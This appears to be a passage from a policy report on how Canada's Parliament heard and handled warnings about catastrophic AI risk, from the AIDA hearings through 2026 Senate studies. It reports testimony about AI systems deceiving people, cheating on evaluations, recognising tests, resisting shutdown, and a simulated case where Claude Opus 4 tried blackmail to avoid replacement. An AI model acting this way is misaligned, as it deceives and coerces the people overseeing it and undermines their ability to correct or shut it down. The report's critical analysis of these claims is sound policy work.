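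The House approved the bill in principle and sent it to the committee in April 2023, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27 Federal Government Releases Amendments to Canada's Proposed AI Law* (2023). The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, promised changes in September, and the committee passed a motion asking for the drafts. Champagne sent the full text of the AI amendments on 28 November, with a letter and guide from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). In the letter, he urged members to pass AIDA at once, arguing that delay would leave AI "unregulated in Canada for many more years". He cited fairness, accountability, public trust and investment, and did not mention catastrophe.

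The amendments replaced the missing definition with seven classes of use:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who receives a service, at what cost and in what order
- identifying people, or judging their behaviour or state of mind, from biometric data
- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

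The cabinet could later add, change or remove classes. A system would count as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into a class (Sookman, 2023, *Government proposals to amend AIDA*). Like Australia's approach, this was hard to apply to general-purpose models, because people can use them in ways the developer does not intend, such as asking a chatbot to help plan an attack. None of the seven classes concerned weapons or national security either.

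A separate set of duties for general-purpose systems partly closed this gap. Before launching a product such as ChatGPT, a developer would have had to assess its risks and take steps to reduce them, according to The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms into proposed AI*. The government could have set different rules for different types of general-purpose system, so it might later have singled out the most powerful ones. But the duties would have applied only once a company put its system on the market or into use. The department's guide specified that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development.

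Champagne proposed all this before the testimony, described below, of the three witnesses who argued most strongly that AI could be catastrophic. Their testimony therefore cannot explain why general-purpose systems were added to the bill, although at least one of the three had spoken to legislators before.

### Harris and weapons of mass destruction

That witness was Jérémie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, a safety company that worked with researchers at the leading laboratories and with partners in US national security. He appeared on 5 December 2023, a week after Champagne's letter. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 101* (2023) records him telling members that safety researchers at the frontier laboratories privately talked about near-future AI as a weapon of mass destruction. He said that laboratories expected systems that could carry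 out catastrophic malware attacks and support the design of biological weapons "in the next few years", and that his own company's research suggested this expectation was reasonable.

He first argued that if existing methods kept working, more computing power would produce more capable systems, and nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear. OpenAI's own researchers, he said, had not known that GPT-4 would be able to deceive people or find security flaws by itself. He also warned that AI nearing superhuman ability might seek power, for instance by preventing people from shutting it off, and that the best systems might already show early signs of this.

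Members could ask for the published research on power-seeking that Harris pointed to, but they could not check what unnamed laboratory staff had told him, which was the basis for much of his comparison with weapons. He expected developers to have scaled up frontier systems by a factor of hundreds to thousands by 2026, when AIDA might come into force. The *International AI Safety Report* later gave a factor of roughly 100, so his estimate was probably too high.

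Harris wanted three changes to AIDA:

1. A ban on developing models above a certain level of computing power, unless the developer could prove that the model would lack certain dangerous abilities.
2. Rules for open-source models, because AIDA as he read it would let him train a model to design and carry out crippling malware attacks and then publish it for anyone to download.
3. Duties during research and development, when a foreign state could steal a model or its developers could lose control of it.

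If nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do, no developer can prove before training that the model will be safe, so the ban would stop all development above the line, at least at first. No member raised this difficulty. Harris told the committee he was "not talking about a blanket ban", only a limit that would last until developers could predict a model's abilities, which would give them a reason to invest in the science of predicting them. That might work, but legislators would have to halt a large industry while they wait for a scientific advance.

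Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, spoke first. He said he had felt like swearing, and that he felt as if he were in a film in which Harris was telling a parliamentary committee that a third world war, this one technological, was coming. He then complained that AI should have had its own bill, and asked other witnesses how this one compared with laws elsewhere.

Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, said that listening to Harris had felt like being "in a horror movie, a sci-fi novel or some intersection of those". He said he did not want to take the risks lightly, and asked how people could write rules for something beyond their intelligence when so much law depends on what a person could reasonably foresee. Harris pointed to the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers above a compute threshold to report the results of tests for abilities such as self-replication and designing biological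 weapons. Regulators can require such tests even when they can't foresee what a model will do.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

Turnbull then asked whether computing power was the key predictor of a system's abilities, and therefore of its risk. He was "reluctant to think it's that simple". The exchange that followed is in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

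Harris agreed that compute was an imperfect measure but called it the best single indicator available. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. Training data also matters, since a model trained on biological sequences would need less compute to become dangerous, and the US order set a lower threshold for such models. Harris therefore advised members to let regulators set and revise the threshold rather than fix it in the statute.

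Jean-François Gagné, who had founded Element AI, asked to respond. He said that developers could now spend heavily on inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it, and make a model perform as if it were ten times bigger. They could also specialise smaller models.

A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations uses a fifth of the American reporting threshold. Under the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same text, would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold. If extra inference lets the smaller model match the larger one, the smaller model's developer gets the same performance without having to report it.

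Harris returned to this later in the meeting, accepting that inference could improve results. He argued that training compute still limited what the underlying model could do and also reflected a developer's ability to pay. Gladstone estimated that the computing for GPT-4 had cost between $40 million and $150 million, and a company with that much to spend could afford an audit.

The later shift towards inference, which Bengio and colleagues described, supports Gagné's objection. His alternative, rules for each use, was weaker. Harris called it a "losing game of whac-a-mole", because nobody could list everything people would do with a general-purpose model. If extra inference can make a model dangerous, regulators would do better to test the model with plenty of inference than to ignore it and regulate only its uses.

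### Two to five years, or twenty to thirty

Harris first gave a timeline for human-level AI after his opening statement, when Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked how AI might change cancer treatment over the next 20 years. Harris answered that a typical estimate from people at the frontier laboratories was "two to five years to reach human-level AI across the board". Counted from the hearing, that window runs from December 2025 to December 2028. Vis asked whether this was a bigger moment than the Gutenberg press, and Harris said it clearly was.

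Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, gave the same range on 29 January 2024. He reasoned that AI was improving while human intelligence stayed roughly the same, so AI would eventually outperform people at everything. AIGS Canada's *"Canada's on us" L'Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27* reproduces his statement.

Tessari L'Allié saw two dangers to public safety. The first was that someone might use an AI smarter than people to design a weapon of mass destruction, which he reasoned it could do if a person can. The second was loss of control. He argued that a system smarter than people was "by definition one that can outcompete us", so nobody could stop one that came to treat humans as a threat. He also warned that companies that kept human staff would lose to those that replaced them.

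The argument about control leaves out that a system that reasons better than its operators still needs access to computers, money or equipment before it can act against them. How much access it gets depends partly on the people who deploy it. Tessari L'Allié did cite research suggesting that AI above a certain level of intelligence might behave adversarially by default without proper precautions. That is a reason to test models and limit their access, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent system would defeat people by definition.

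He added that engineers at the frontier laboratories thought there was a 5% to 10% chance that someone would build human-level AI in 2024. Nobody built it that year, as those engineers had thought most likely.

Todd Bailey of Scale AI, a Canadian industry group (not the American company of the same name), told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) that fear "is not a worthy legislator". In his opening statement, he called AI "still just math that makes predictions based on data". He wanted clear rules for known or foreseeable dangers and a way to adapt those rules when unknown dangers emerged. He said vague rules would drive Canadian AI companies abroad and leave Canadians dependent on foreign ones.

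Rick Perkins, a Conservative, asked Bailey and Tessari L'Allié how he was supposed to reconcile "just advanced math" with a technology that could end humanity in two to five years. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology* records their answers. Bailey said he thought there was a consensus among experts that world-ending risk was "maybe 20 years out, maybe 30 years out", which left time to regulate. Tessari L'Allié replied that computing power, data, algorithmic efficiency and investment were all growing exponentially, and that, as with COVID, almost nothing might happen for a long time and then a great deal all at once.

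Perkins had conflated two claims. Tessari L'Allié had given two to five years for human-level AI and no date for extinction, while Bailey's estimate was for a catastrophe. Both could be right if the catastrophe came long after the technology, or never. Neither named a survey or a study, and exponential growth in what goes into AI doesn't determine when it will match a person. The gap between the estimates mattered for the bill because witnesses expected the detailed regulations to take about two years after the law passed. Bailey's estimate left time for that, but under Tessari L'Allié's, human-level AI might arrive first.

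Tessari L'Allié asked for amendments to address the dangers he described. He said the list of high-impact systems should include abilities, such as autonomous self-improvement, as well as uses, and gave the example of a system copying itself onto other people's computers. He also wanted the law to cover research and development, open-source models, government and the military.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, told members at the same hearing that AIDA should address the "potentially catastrophic risk posed by large models". In an answer to Bailey, she added that she didn't think this concern was based only on fear. She asked for a mandatory registry of large models, through AIDA or a separate law, to give the government basic information about their developers, risks and legal compliance. A registry would be useful regardless of when AGI arrives,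 and would impose little burden if the fears prove wrong. Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, followed up on her idea of temporary "safe harbours", which would protect companies from liability if they followed approved practices.

### Bengio's three requests

Yoshua Bengio appeared by video a week later, on 5 February. He was the committee's best-known witness on the subject and co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 108* (2024), he told members that he and many colleagues had shortened their estimates for AGI, which researchers had once put decades or even centuries away. He now believed that superhuman AI "could be developed in the next two decades", and possibly in the next few years. He said the low end of that range was extremely worrying because "we're not ready".

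This forecast is wider and more careful than the two to five years that Harris and Tessari L'Allié had reported, but it is also harder to prove wrong because it covers almost any date up to 2044. Bengio argued that because the timing was very uncertain, an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than no law or a long postponement. His case for acting quickly didn't require the early date to be likely.

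He supported AIDA broadly and highlighted three requests from his written submission.

AIDA's requirements would take about two years to become enforceable, but Bengio wanted some duties to apply as soon as Parliament passed the law. Developers of systems above a certain level of capability would join a registry, report to the government on their safety and security measures, and provide safety assessments. The regulator would use this information to set conditions for later permits to develop and deploy such systems.

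He said AI systems should count as high-impact if they threaten national security or society. His examples were systems that are easy to adapt for designing cyberattacks and weapons, that can deceive and manipulate people at least as well as a human could, or that can copy themselves against their programming.

Bengio thought the bill missed risks that arise early in a system's life. He said developers should register a system and show that it is safe and secure before they fully train it, and again before they release it.

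For the registry, he suggested starting with the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and letting the regulator adjust it. The transcript mistakenly adds "per second" after the number, but the US order counted total operations. A statute with the same error would have had no effect, because reaching 10²⁶ operations per second would take about 320 billion A100 chips, each performing 312 trillion operations a second.

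Even the correct figure was lenient compared with the European threshold, which is ten times lower, although Bengio told the committee that Europe had adopted "more or less the same system". A Canadian registry set at the American figure would not have included Meta's Llama 3.1, for example. A high threshold would, however, spare nearly every Canadian business, which was the concern of the first member to question him.

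### Scallops and blank cheques

That member was Perkins, who represented a fishing district in Nova Scotia where a company was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. He did not think this was "high impact" in any sense that mattered to the public, but he worried that the amendments on general-purpose systems and machine learning would cover it anyway.

Bengio said no, arguing that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if people misused them and that their harms were the hardest to predict. He was much less worried about systems that can answer only one kind of question. He thought stricter oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to build specialised ones, which are what most businesses, scientists and doctors want.

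Bengio had the stronger argument about the scallops. A program that sorts shellfish is very far from general-purpose AI, and it fits none of the seven high-impact classes. But Perkins's question was reasonable, because the amendments mentioned machine learning models as well as general-purpose systems, and a small business reading the bill without a lawyer could easily have concluded that it was covered.

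Perkins objected more strongly to the claim that an imperfect law was better than none. He said Parliament typically takes five to ten years to return to a subject, so any flaws would remain for a long time. He also disliked giving the department a "blank cheque" to change the rules without coming back to Parliament. Sookman had made much the same complaint, calling the bill's treatment of Parliament's role a structural defect that the minister's letter did little to fix.

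It was hard to satisfy both men. If Bengio was right about the pace of AI, detailed rules in the statute would soon be out of date, so the regulator needed room to change them. But giving the regulator more room left less for Parliament to decide. Hadfield had already complained that Champagne's amendments went too far in moving requirements into the statute, which made it less adaptable. One possible compromise, close to what Bengio proposed, was for Parliament to set the principle, such as a duty to register and test powerful models, and leave the threshold to the regulator.

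Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked whether Bengio wanted AI companies to have to prove their products safe, as drug manufacturers must. Bengio said yes, and added that the same was true of bridges and trains. Généreux doubted that criminals would obey the law. Bengio answered that the law would make legitimate companies protect their systems from theft, but that only treaties could deal with systems built abroad. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party and Turnbull asked about the voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI that the government had already introduced. Bengio, who had signed the code, thought it useful but vague, and warned that without binding rules the least responsible companies would win.

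Vis told the committee that he had a one-year-old daughter and was hearing about "these 20-year threats" that would arrive as she turned 21. He wondered whether legislators were fooling themselves that they could stop any of it. Bengio conceded that nothing known at the time could guarantee safety, but said it would be foolish not to try to improve the odds. Vis had picked the far end of Bengio's range, and Perkins had treated a forecast of human-level AI as a forecast of extinction. Both still engaged with a forecast, which no senator did in the record of the Australian inquiry.

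### The other critics

Many witnesses thought the bill had more pressing problems for the committee to address. Van Bynen noted that some had advised members to "rip up the bill and start all over again".

Erica Ifill, a journalist who appeared with Harris, objected that the government had drafted AIDA without public consultation and had left its proposed AI commissioner dependent on the minister. Her main concern was existing discrimination. She cited a 2019 US federal study in which some facial recognition systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Because the bill defined harm as something done to an individual, she thought it would not cover harm to whole communities. She wanted AIDA to become a separate bill. According to a House of Commons transcript, another witness on 7 December criticised the concentration of wealth in the AI industry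 and the risk of mass surveillance.

In remarks recorded by openparliament.ca, a committee member later defended the process by citing 86 witnesses, 20 committee meetings, 59 written briefs and more than 300 meetings and consultations by the minister and department. The consultation was extensive, but most of it came after the government had introduced the bill, so it doesn't fully answer Ifill's criticism.

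Business witnesses had a different complaint. Gagné feared that broad, vague duties would send investment elsewhere, and pointed out that Canadian firms were already training large models in the United States, partly because of Canadian copyright law. Harris, who had built start-ups in Silicon Valley, thought its main attraction was better investors.

| Witness | Main concern | Position on AIDA |
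|---|---|---|
| Harris | Mass-casualty misuse, loss of control | Better than nothing, with major amendments |
| Tessari L'Allié | Smarter-than-human AI | Pass it, and add dangerous abilities and research |
| Hadfield | Large models, slow legislation | Pass it as soon as possible |
| Bengio | Superhuman AI, possibly within years | Pass it, with some duties at once |
| Jennifer Quaid and Céline Castets-Renard, University of Ottawa | Enforcement and fundamental rights | Pass it, with improvements |
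| Gagné | Vague rules and lost investment | Not in its current form |
| Bailey | Legislation driven by fear | Split it from the privacy law and take more time |
| Ifill | Discrimination and lack of consultation | Make it a separate bill |

All four witnesses who stressed catastrophic risk wanted Parliament to pass AIDA, even though it barely addressed that risk, because they preferred to have a regulator in place and improve the rules later. Critics who found the bill too vague, too hasty or too weak on rights had less reason to accept this approach, because they did not expect delay to be as dangerous.

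The rights critics and the catastrophe witnesses partly agreed. Hadfield, like Ifill, criticised the focus on individual harm, though for her the missing harms were financial instability, election interference and threats to national security. The bill's definition of harm was less of an obstacle for the worst cases, because even a mass biological attack physically harms individuals. For such cases, AIDA lacked a class that covered the model before anyone used it.

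The hearings also covered present harms. At the hearing with Harris, members asked about biased hiring, predictive policing and facial recognition. At Bengio's, they asked about deepfakes, scams and whether people could meaningfully consent to the use of their data. Bengio named disinformation as the most immediate danger, ahead of cyberattacks and weapons.

### What happened to the requests

None of Bengio's three requests became law. Champagne's amendments, proposed before Bengio testified, would have met part of the third by requiring developers to assess general-purpose systems before releasing them. But the amendments excluded the research stage, when Bengio wanted the duties to begin. Their seven classes of high-impact systems did not include national security, and the committee never reported a version of the bill that added national security or a registry.

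The committee had to fit its AI hearings around other business. On 11 January 2024 it met to discuss rising mobile phone bills, but ran out of time to vote on a motion and suspended the meeting. It had to deal with that motion before it could hear Tessari L'Allié, Hadfield and Bailey on 29 January. A week later, after letting Bengio and his fellow witnesses go, members turned straight to another motion on phone bills. openparliament.ca's *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024* (2024) lists 26 meeting dates from January to mid-June. In that period the committee studied phone prices, a federal clean-technology fund and foreign workers at a battery plant in Windsor, Ontario, as well as C-27.

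The bill's structure made things worse. Committees normally vote on a bill clause by clause and in order, and AIDA came after two parts on privacy, so any proposal for a registry of powerful AI models had to wait until members settled their differences over consumer data. Généreux, Ifill and Bailey had all argued, probably rightly, for separating the two subjects. Masse had listed the steps that would remain after the committee finished: a vote in the House, passage through the Senate, and a return to the House if senators changed anything.

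Bill C-27 died in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, the same day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and kills government bills that have not passed. The bill had been introduced two and a half years earlier.

By the five tests, Canada's committee heard and questioned the claims about catastrophic risk and timelines, but never set out either in a report on the bill. The minister formally proposed duties for general-purpose models, which comes close to the fourth test, although he gave other reasons for them in his letter. Canada now has an AI safety institute, but it did not come from AIDA. Developers of the most powerful models were left with only the voluntary code that Bengio had called too vague. *Evidence Number 041* (2026) shows that the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology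 returned to AI under a motion of 22 September 2025, this time to study the technology with no bill to amend.

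## Canada's new parliamentary studies from late 2025

After the AI bill died, Canada's Parliament returned to the subject without a bill to consider. Rosemary Moodie, a senator from Ontario, opened a Senate inquiry on AI in mid-2025 (a Senate inquiry is a debate that ends without a vote). On 17 September the House of Commons ethics committee adopted a motion to study AI and how to regulate it. The industry committee, which had handled the failed bill, adopted its own motion five days later. On 2 October the Senate authorised its social affairs committee, which Moodie chaired, to study AI's effects and report by the end of 2026. The Senate's transport and communications committee and its human rights committee also took up AI.

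Witnesses asked for more than most had in 2023 and 2024, when the main proposals were a registry of powerful models and early duties for their developers. Several wanted Canada to help bring about a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which goes a step beyond AGI and surpasses people at every mental task. But members had no bill to amend, so they could at most include these proposals in a report.

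### The statement behind the ethics study

Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois told witnesses on 26 November that he had proposed the ethics committee's study after reading a statement by Hinton, Bengio and others. "It blew me away", he said, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025). He called it the "Statement on Superintelligence", but the words he cited, about extinction, pandemics and nuclear war, come from the one-sentence statement of 2023. The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, after the committee had adopted his motion.

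The mix-up matters little because a legislator still named a warning about extinction as his reason for starting a study. That is unusually direct evidence that such a warning led a parliament to act, even if only by holding hearings.

### Goals that nobody set

The committee's first witnesses were Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer. MIRI is a non-profit that helped create the field of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI's goals and behavior reliably match what people intend.

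Bourgon told members that if companies kept racing towards superintelligence with today's techniques, people would by default lose control of it, and this would probably end in human extinction. He explained that developers train modern AI by trial and error instead of writing it line by line, so they have little insight into how it works, and it picks up behaviour nobody wanted. He said frontier models already cheat on evaluations, show signs of attempted deception in their written reasoning, and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He called this behaviour concerning but not catastrophic in the systems of the time.

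Thériault then read from a newspaper article about Bengio's fears. It described a simulated experiment in which Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair and that a newer version would soon replace the model. The model tried to blackmail the engineer, though nobody had told it to.

Bourgon said researchers had expected such behaviour. Even without a human-like desire to live, a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal, because each of these makes the task easier to complete.

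This argument is strongest for a system that plans single-mindedly towards one goal, and it is less clear how well that describes a chatbot. The experiment showed that a model can choose blackmail when the situation encourages it, but did not measure how often it would do so in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is, but it could also look worse than it is if it behaves badly because the scenario reads like fiction.

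Bourgon wanted the House to ask the heads of the leading AI companies to testify under oath, and Canada to start an international discussion about stopping the race. He also explained MIRI's proposal for an "off-switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier development if governments agreed to. Building it would not commit anyone to using it, so a member who thought extinction unlikely could still support it as insurance. When Conservative member Michael Barrett asked about a moratorium, Bourgon replied that one developer slowing down would not stop others from building a dangerous system.

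Guilmain warned members against assuming that newer, faster or heavier laws were better. He pointed out that the last version of the failed bill had at least 70 references to future regulations in 20 pages. He said he could not define superintelligence, and questioned whether legislators should place a moratorium on something they could not define. He also described a small-town CrossFit gym that wanted to use AI to track its members' movements, which he said would face compliance assessments, policies and record-keeping under the EU's AI Act. That example is an argument against broad rules for ordinary businesses. Bourgon had not proposed such rules, and had told members that Canada could keep its chatbots, self-driving cars and drug-discovery tools.

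Gabriel Hardy, another Conservative, sorted people into AI doomers, realists and enthusiasts, and put Bourgon in the first group. He recalled that scientists had once said a person travelling in a car at 100 km an hour would die. Bourgon agreed that many past warnings about technology had been wrong, but said nuclear weapons had turned out to be real. He thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could automate the work of inventing and automating things.

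### How do you ban something you can't recognise?

On 1 December the committee heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run Conjecture, an AI safety company. Both also work with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In the committee's *Evidence* (2025) for that day, Leahy asked Canada to do three things:

1. Publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction.
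2. Begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, and to restrict and monitor its precursors.
3. Prevent anyone from developing it in Canada.

Leahy gave the committee the definition of superintelligence that Guilmain had lacked. He described it as AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant mental tasks and can act "beyond human oversight and control". But this definition assumes part of what he needed to show, because it makes the ability to escape control a requirement for superintelligence. It leaves open whether AI that outperforms people would have to be able to escape human control.

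The definition also gives an inspector little to look for. The two witnesses conceded that developers might not recognise the first superintelligent system until it was too late. They therefore focused largely on precursors, such as AI that improves itself without human oversight, the release of powerful models for anyone to download, and very large data centres, which they wanted to fit with stop buttons. Alfour admitted that the list would change as the technology did. When Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked what a safety institute should measure, he suggested tracking how few people a company needs to develop new AI. That measure would be more practical for a treaty than the definition, since an inspector could at least try to count the people involved.

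Hardy and Barrett asked what would happen if Canada or its allies held back and Russia or China did not. The witnesses answered that no country could control superintelligence, so whoever built it would lose along with everyone else. They accepted that the race before that point was real, because countries can benefit from stronger systems that they can still steer. This answer depends on rival governments sharing the witnesses' view of the danger. Two months later, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, acknowledged to the same committee that the United States and China would keep pursuing superintelligence as long as they believed it would give them power.

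Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, asked whether the witnesses wanted to halt the development of these technologies or their use. They replied that they wanted to halt only the development of superintelligence. One of them said nuclear weapons are easier to control because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to hide, whereas a superintelligent system would probably be a computer file that nobody could fully delete.

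### "Decades away or less"

Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, was the only witness in the second hour on 1 December. Barrett asked her whether superintelligence was five years away, ten years away or further off. She said that she was not a technologist but that, from what technologists were saying, "we are decades away or less", and she had no reason to disbelieve them. She recalled a class years earlier in which Hinton had suggested that AGI was hundreds of years away.

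Her answer was honest about its source but of little use to Barrett, because it was compatible with both of his dates and with many later ones. Other witnesses were more specific:

| Witness | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgon | 26 November 2025 | Companies expect to approach AI that can do all mental work within a few years, though it could take ten |
| Leahy | 1 December 2025 | Superintelligence by 2030 or sooner, according to leading scientists |
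| Wyatt Tessari L'Allié | 26 January 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI possible in two to five years, according to company heads and other experts |
| Aguirre | 2 February 2026 | AI that can do any mental task a person can within one to five years, if progress continues |
| David Krueger | 2 February 2026 | Superintelligence in about five years if nobody acts |
| Hinton | 26 February 2026 | AI more intelligent than people within 20 years, according to most experts |

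These forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because Aguirre's was for AGI and Krueger's was for superintelligence, and Hinton gave an outer limit while others gave a likely date. But four of the six witnesses were repeating other people's estimates, so similar numbers may have come from the same few sources.

Tessari L'Allié had also given two to five years when he testified on the failed bill in January 2024, so the start of his range had moved from 2026 to 2028. His first forecast was for human-level AI and his second was for smarter-than-human AI. The first range runs until January 2029, so it is too early to call it wrong.

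### Fear, evidence and sandwiches

The ethics committee's *Evidence* (2026) for 26 January records Barrett pressing Tessari L'Allié on how to avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié answered that present harms, such as chatbots talking teenagers into suicide and AI-powered cyberattacks, did not by themselves justify reorganising the whole government, but mattered to him because of where the technology was heading. He wanted Canada to make AI a cabinet-level priority, lead global talks, prepare for the secondary effects and hold public hearings across the country. Barrett ended by suggesting that Parliament might first have to address the harms already happening.

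A week later Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a way to do both. In the committee's *Evidence* (2026) for 2 February, he said that Canada regulated AI less than sandwiches. He wanted companies to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug makers must. He said legislators could start with chatbots for children, which he thought could win political support, and later add national security tests, such as whether a model could teach terrorists to make biological weapons.

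Tegmark denied wanting a pause on AI, but his standard could amount to one for the most capable models. Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, had just told the same hearing that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Jérémie Harris's proposed ban had the same problem in 2023. A more workable rule would set a tolerable level of risk, but none of the three witnesses at Tegmark's hearing proposed one in his opening statement.

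Tegmark also made serious historical errors. He told members that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had harmed more than 100,000 babies in North America and led to the creation of the US Food and Drug Administration. The worldwide figure is closer to 10,000. The agency already existed and had refused to approve the drug, which would have been a better argument for testing products before sale.

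Krueger went furthest, proposing that the world stop making advanced AI chips and shut the factories that produce them. Aguirre preferred to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Meanwhile, he wanted Canada to encourage "tool AI" built for particular purposes, such as detecting cancer.

The advocates of lighter regulation also treated frontier systems as a separate problem. Piovesan favoured the British and Singaporean approaches, which rely on guidance and existing regulators, but said that frontier AI should be treated differently from an assistant in a law office. Barry Sookman, the lawyer who had criticised the failed bill, also argued for light rules with caution about frontier systems. This distinction would have given the government a practical basis for a narrow bill if it had wanted one.

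### The minister appears

Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, appeared before the ethics committee on 5 February, after ten requests, by Thériault's count. He had earlier spoken of moving away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". In the committee's *Evidence* (2026), he summarised the coming national strategy as "build, empower and protect". Under "protect", he mentioned the Canadian AI safety institute, privacy, and children's safety online. In his opening statement, he referred to the risks of advanced AI but did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

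Thériault, who had wanted to question the minister about his approach, spent his first six minutes on the government's public consultation. Officials had used AI to help analyse more than 11,000 responses in eight days, instead of an estimated eight months or more. About 160 academics, lawyers and other critics had objected that the consultation was rushed and slanted towards business. The consultation was a legitimate subject, but it took time he could have spent on the warning that had led him to propose the study.

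### Hinton and Bengio in the Senate

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work behind modern AI, told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology on 26 February that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of beings more intelligent than themselves (*Evidence*, 2026). If researchers found no solution before such AI arrived, he said, "I think we're toast". He estimated that perhaps 1% of AI researchers were working on the problem, and he wanted governments to fund many more.

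Hinton told senators that he did not believe in slowing AI down, because it had too many good uses. Three weeks earlier, Krueger had asked members of the House to slow it down. Both men had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so they disagreed on policy despite agreeing about the danger. Hinton described himself as "a complete amateur at policy". When asked what he would do as a parliamentarian, he said he would require chatbots to be tested before release and prepare for mass unemployment.

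David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had led a safety evaluation team at Anthropic, warned that humanity could gradually lose control of its future even if AI never rebels. Governments invest in citizens partly because they need their work. If AI did nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, he argued, people would lose their bargaining power, and states would have less reason to look after them. Elections give some protection, since pensioners have political power without doing paid work, but pensioners live in economies that still depend on other people's labour.

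Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the discussion to failures that had already happened, including wrong translations in immigration cases and people wrongly denied benefits. She said there was "nothing hypothetical" about these harms. Yet Raji, Hinton and Tessari L'Allié, who appeared on the same day, all wanted developers to test systems before releasing them. Senators could accept this request more easily than a worldwide ban, because they could support it for whichever reason persuaded them most.

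Bengio followed on 12 March, repeating the warning about models that recognise when they are being tested (committee *Evidence*, 2026). In his opening statement, he spoke less about the details of regulation than he had in his 2024 requests, and more about power. He worried that a foreign government could cut off Canada's access to the best AI overnight, and wanted Canada to build safe frontier systems with other middle-sized countries. Leahy also took his warnings to the Senate's transport and communications committee.

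### What the senators recommended

The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology published an interim report in June 2026, after six meetings and 29 witnesses. The committee recorded that many experts, including inventors of critical AI technologies, had warned of "an existential threat to humanity". The warning appears alongside low public trust, slow adoption and dependence on foreign suppliers, and the committee neither endorsed nor rejected it. The report still meets the third of the five tests for catastrophic risk. The House industry committee never reached that test with the failed bill. The report's main text gives no forecast of AGI timelines, and its glossary describes both AGI and superintelligence as "hypothetical".

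The fifth of its seven recommendations called for a comprehensive AI law, with testing before release and an independent regulator. The committee wanted the precautionary principle to guide this law. In Canada, that principle means that governments should not delay decisions about serious or irreversible harm because of scientific uncertainty. The principle answers the objection that the evidence for catastrophe is too weak to act on.

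Even so, the recommendation falls just short of the fourth test because it covers AI in general, sets no separate duties for the most capable models, and does not mention testing models for loss of control or for help with weapons. The committee instead listed superintelligence as a topic for future study, including emergency preparedness and "crisis response".

The Senate of Canada's human rights committee has also published a report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose executive summary concentrates on jobs, discrimination and surveillance at work. The House ethics committee, which had heard some of the starkest testimony, was slower. In April 2026 its chair blamed competing priorities and "parliamentary gamesmanship" for delaying its AI study, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026).

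### A chatbot bill

On 4 June 2026, the government published its national strategy, which commits it to working with other countries on AI safety. Six days later it introduced a narrower measure, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would restrict social media for children under 16, give chatbot services new duties over harmful content and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. Both came before the senators' interim report. The senators welcomed the bill but noted that it was not a general law on AI.

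C-34 followed months of public anger about chatbots, particularly after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Senators had discussed an AI company's decision not to alert anyone about the shooter before the attack. Tegmark had predicted that child safety would be the easiest place to start. A commission that already supervises chatbots could later take on tests for dangerous abilities, but only if Parliament gave it that job.

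Catastrophic risk came up again in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". Solomon replied that the government was following the situation closely and that solutions existed (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). Within days, the heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action, which President Trump strongly opposed (Karadeglija, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026).

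The social affairs committee's final report is due on 31 December 2026. Legree (2026) reports in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* that members of several parties are also interested in creating a permanent House committee on AI. Unlike the industry and ethics committees, it would not have to fit AI around subjects such as phone charges or access to information, but it could amend legislation only if it had a bill before it.

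## The European Parliament's 2023 position on foundation models

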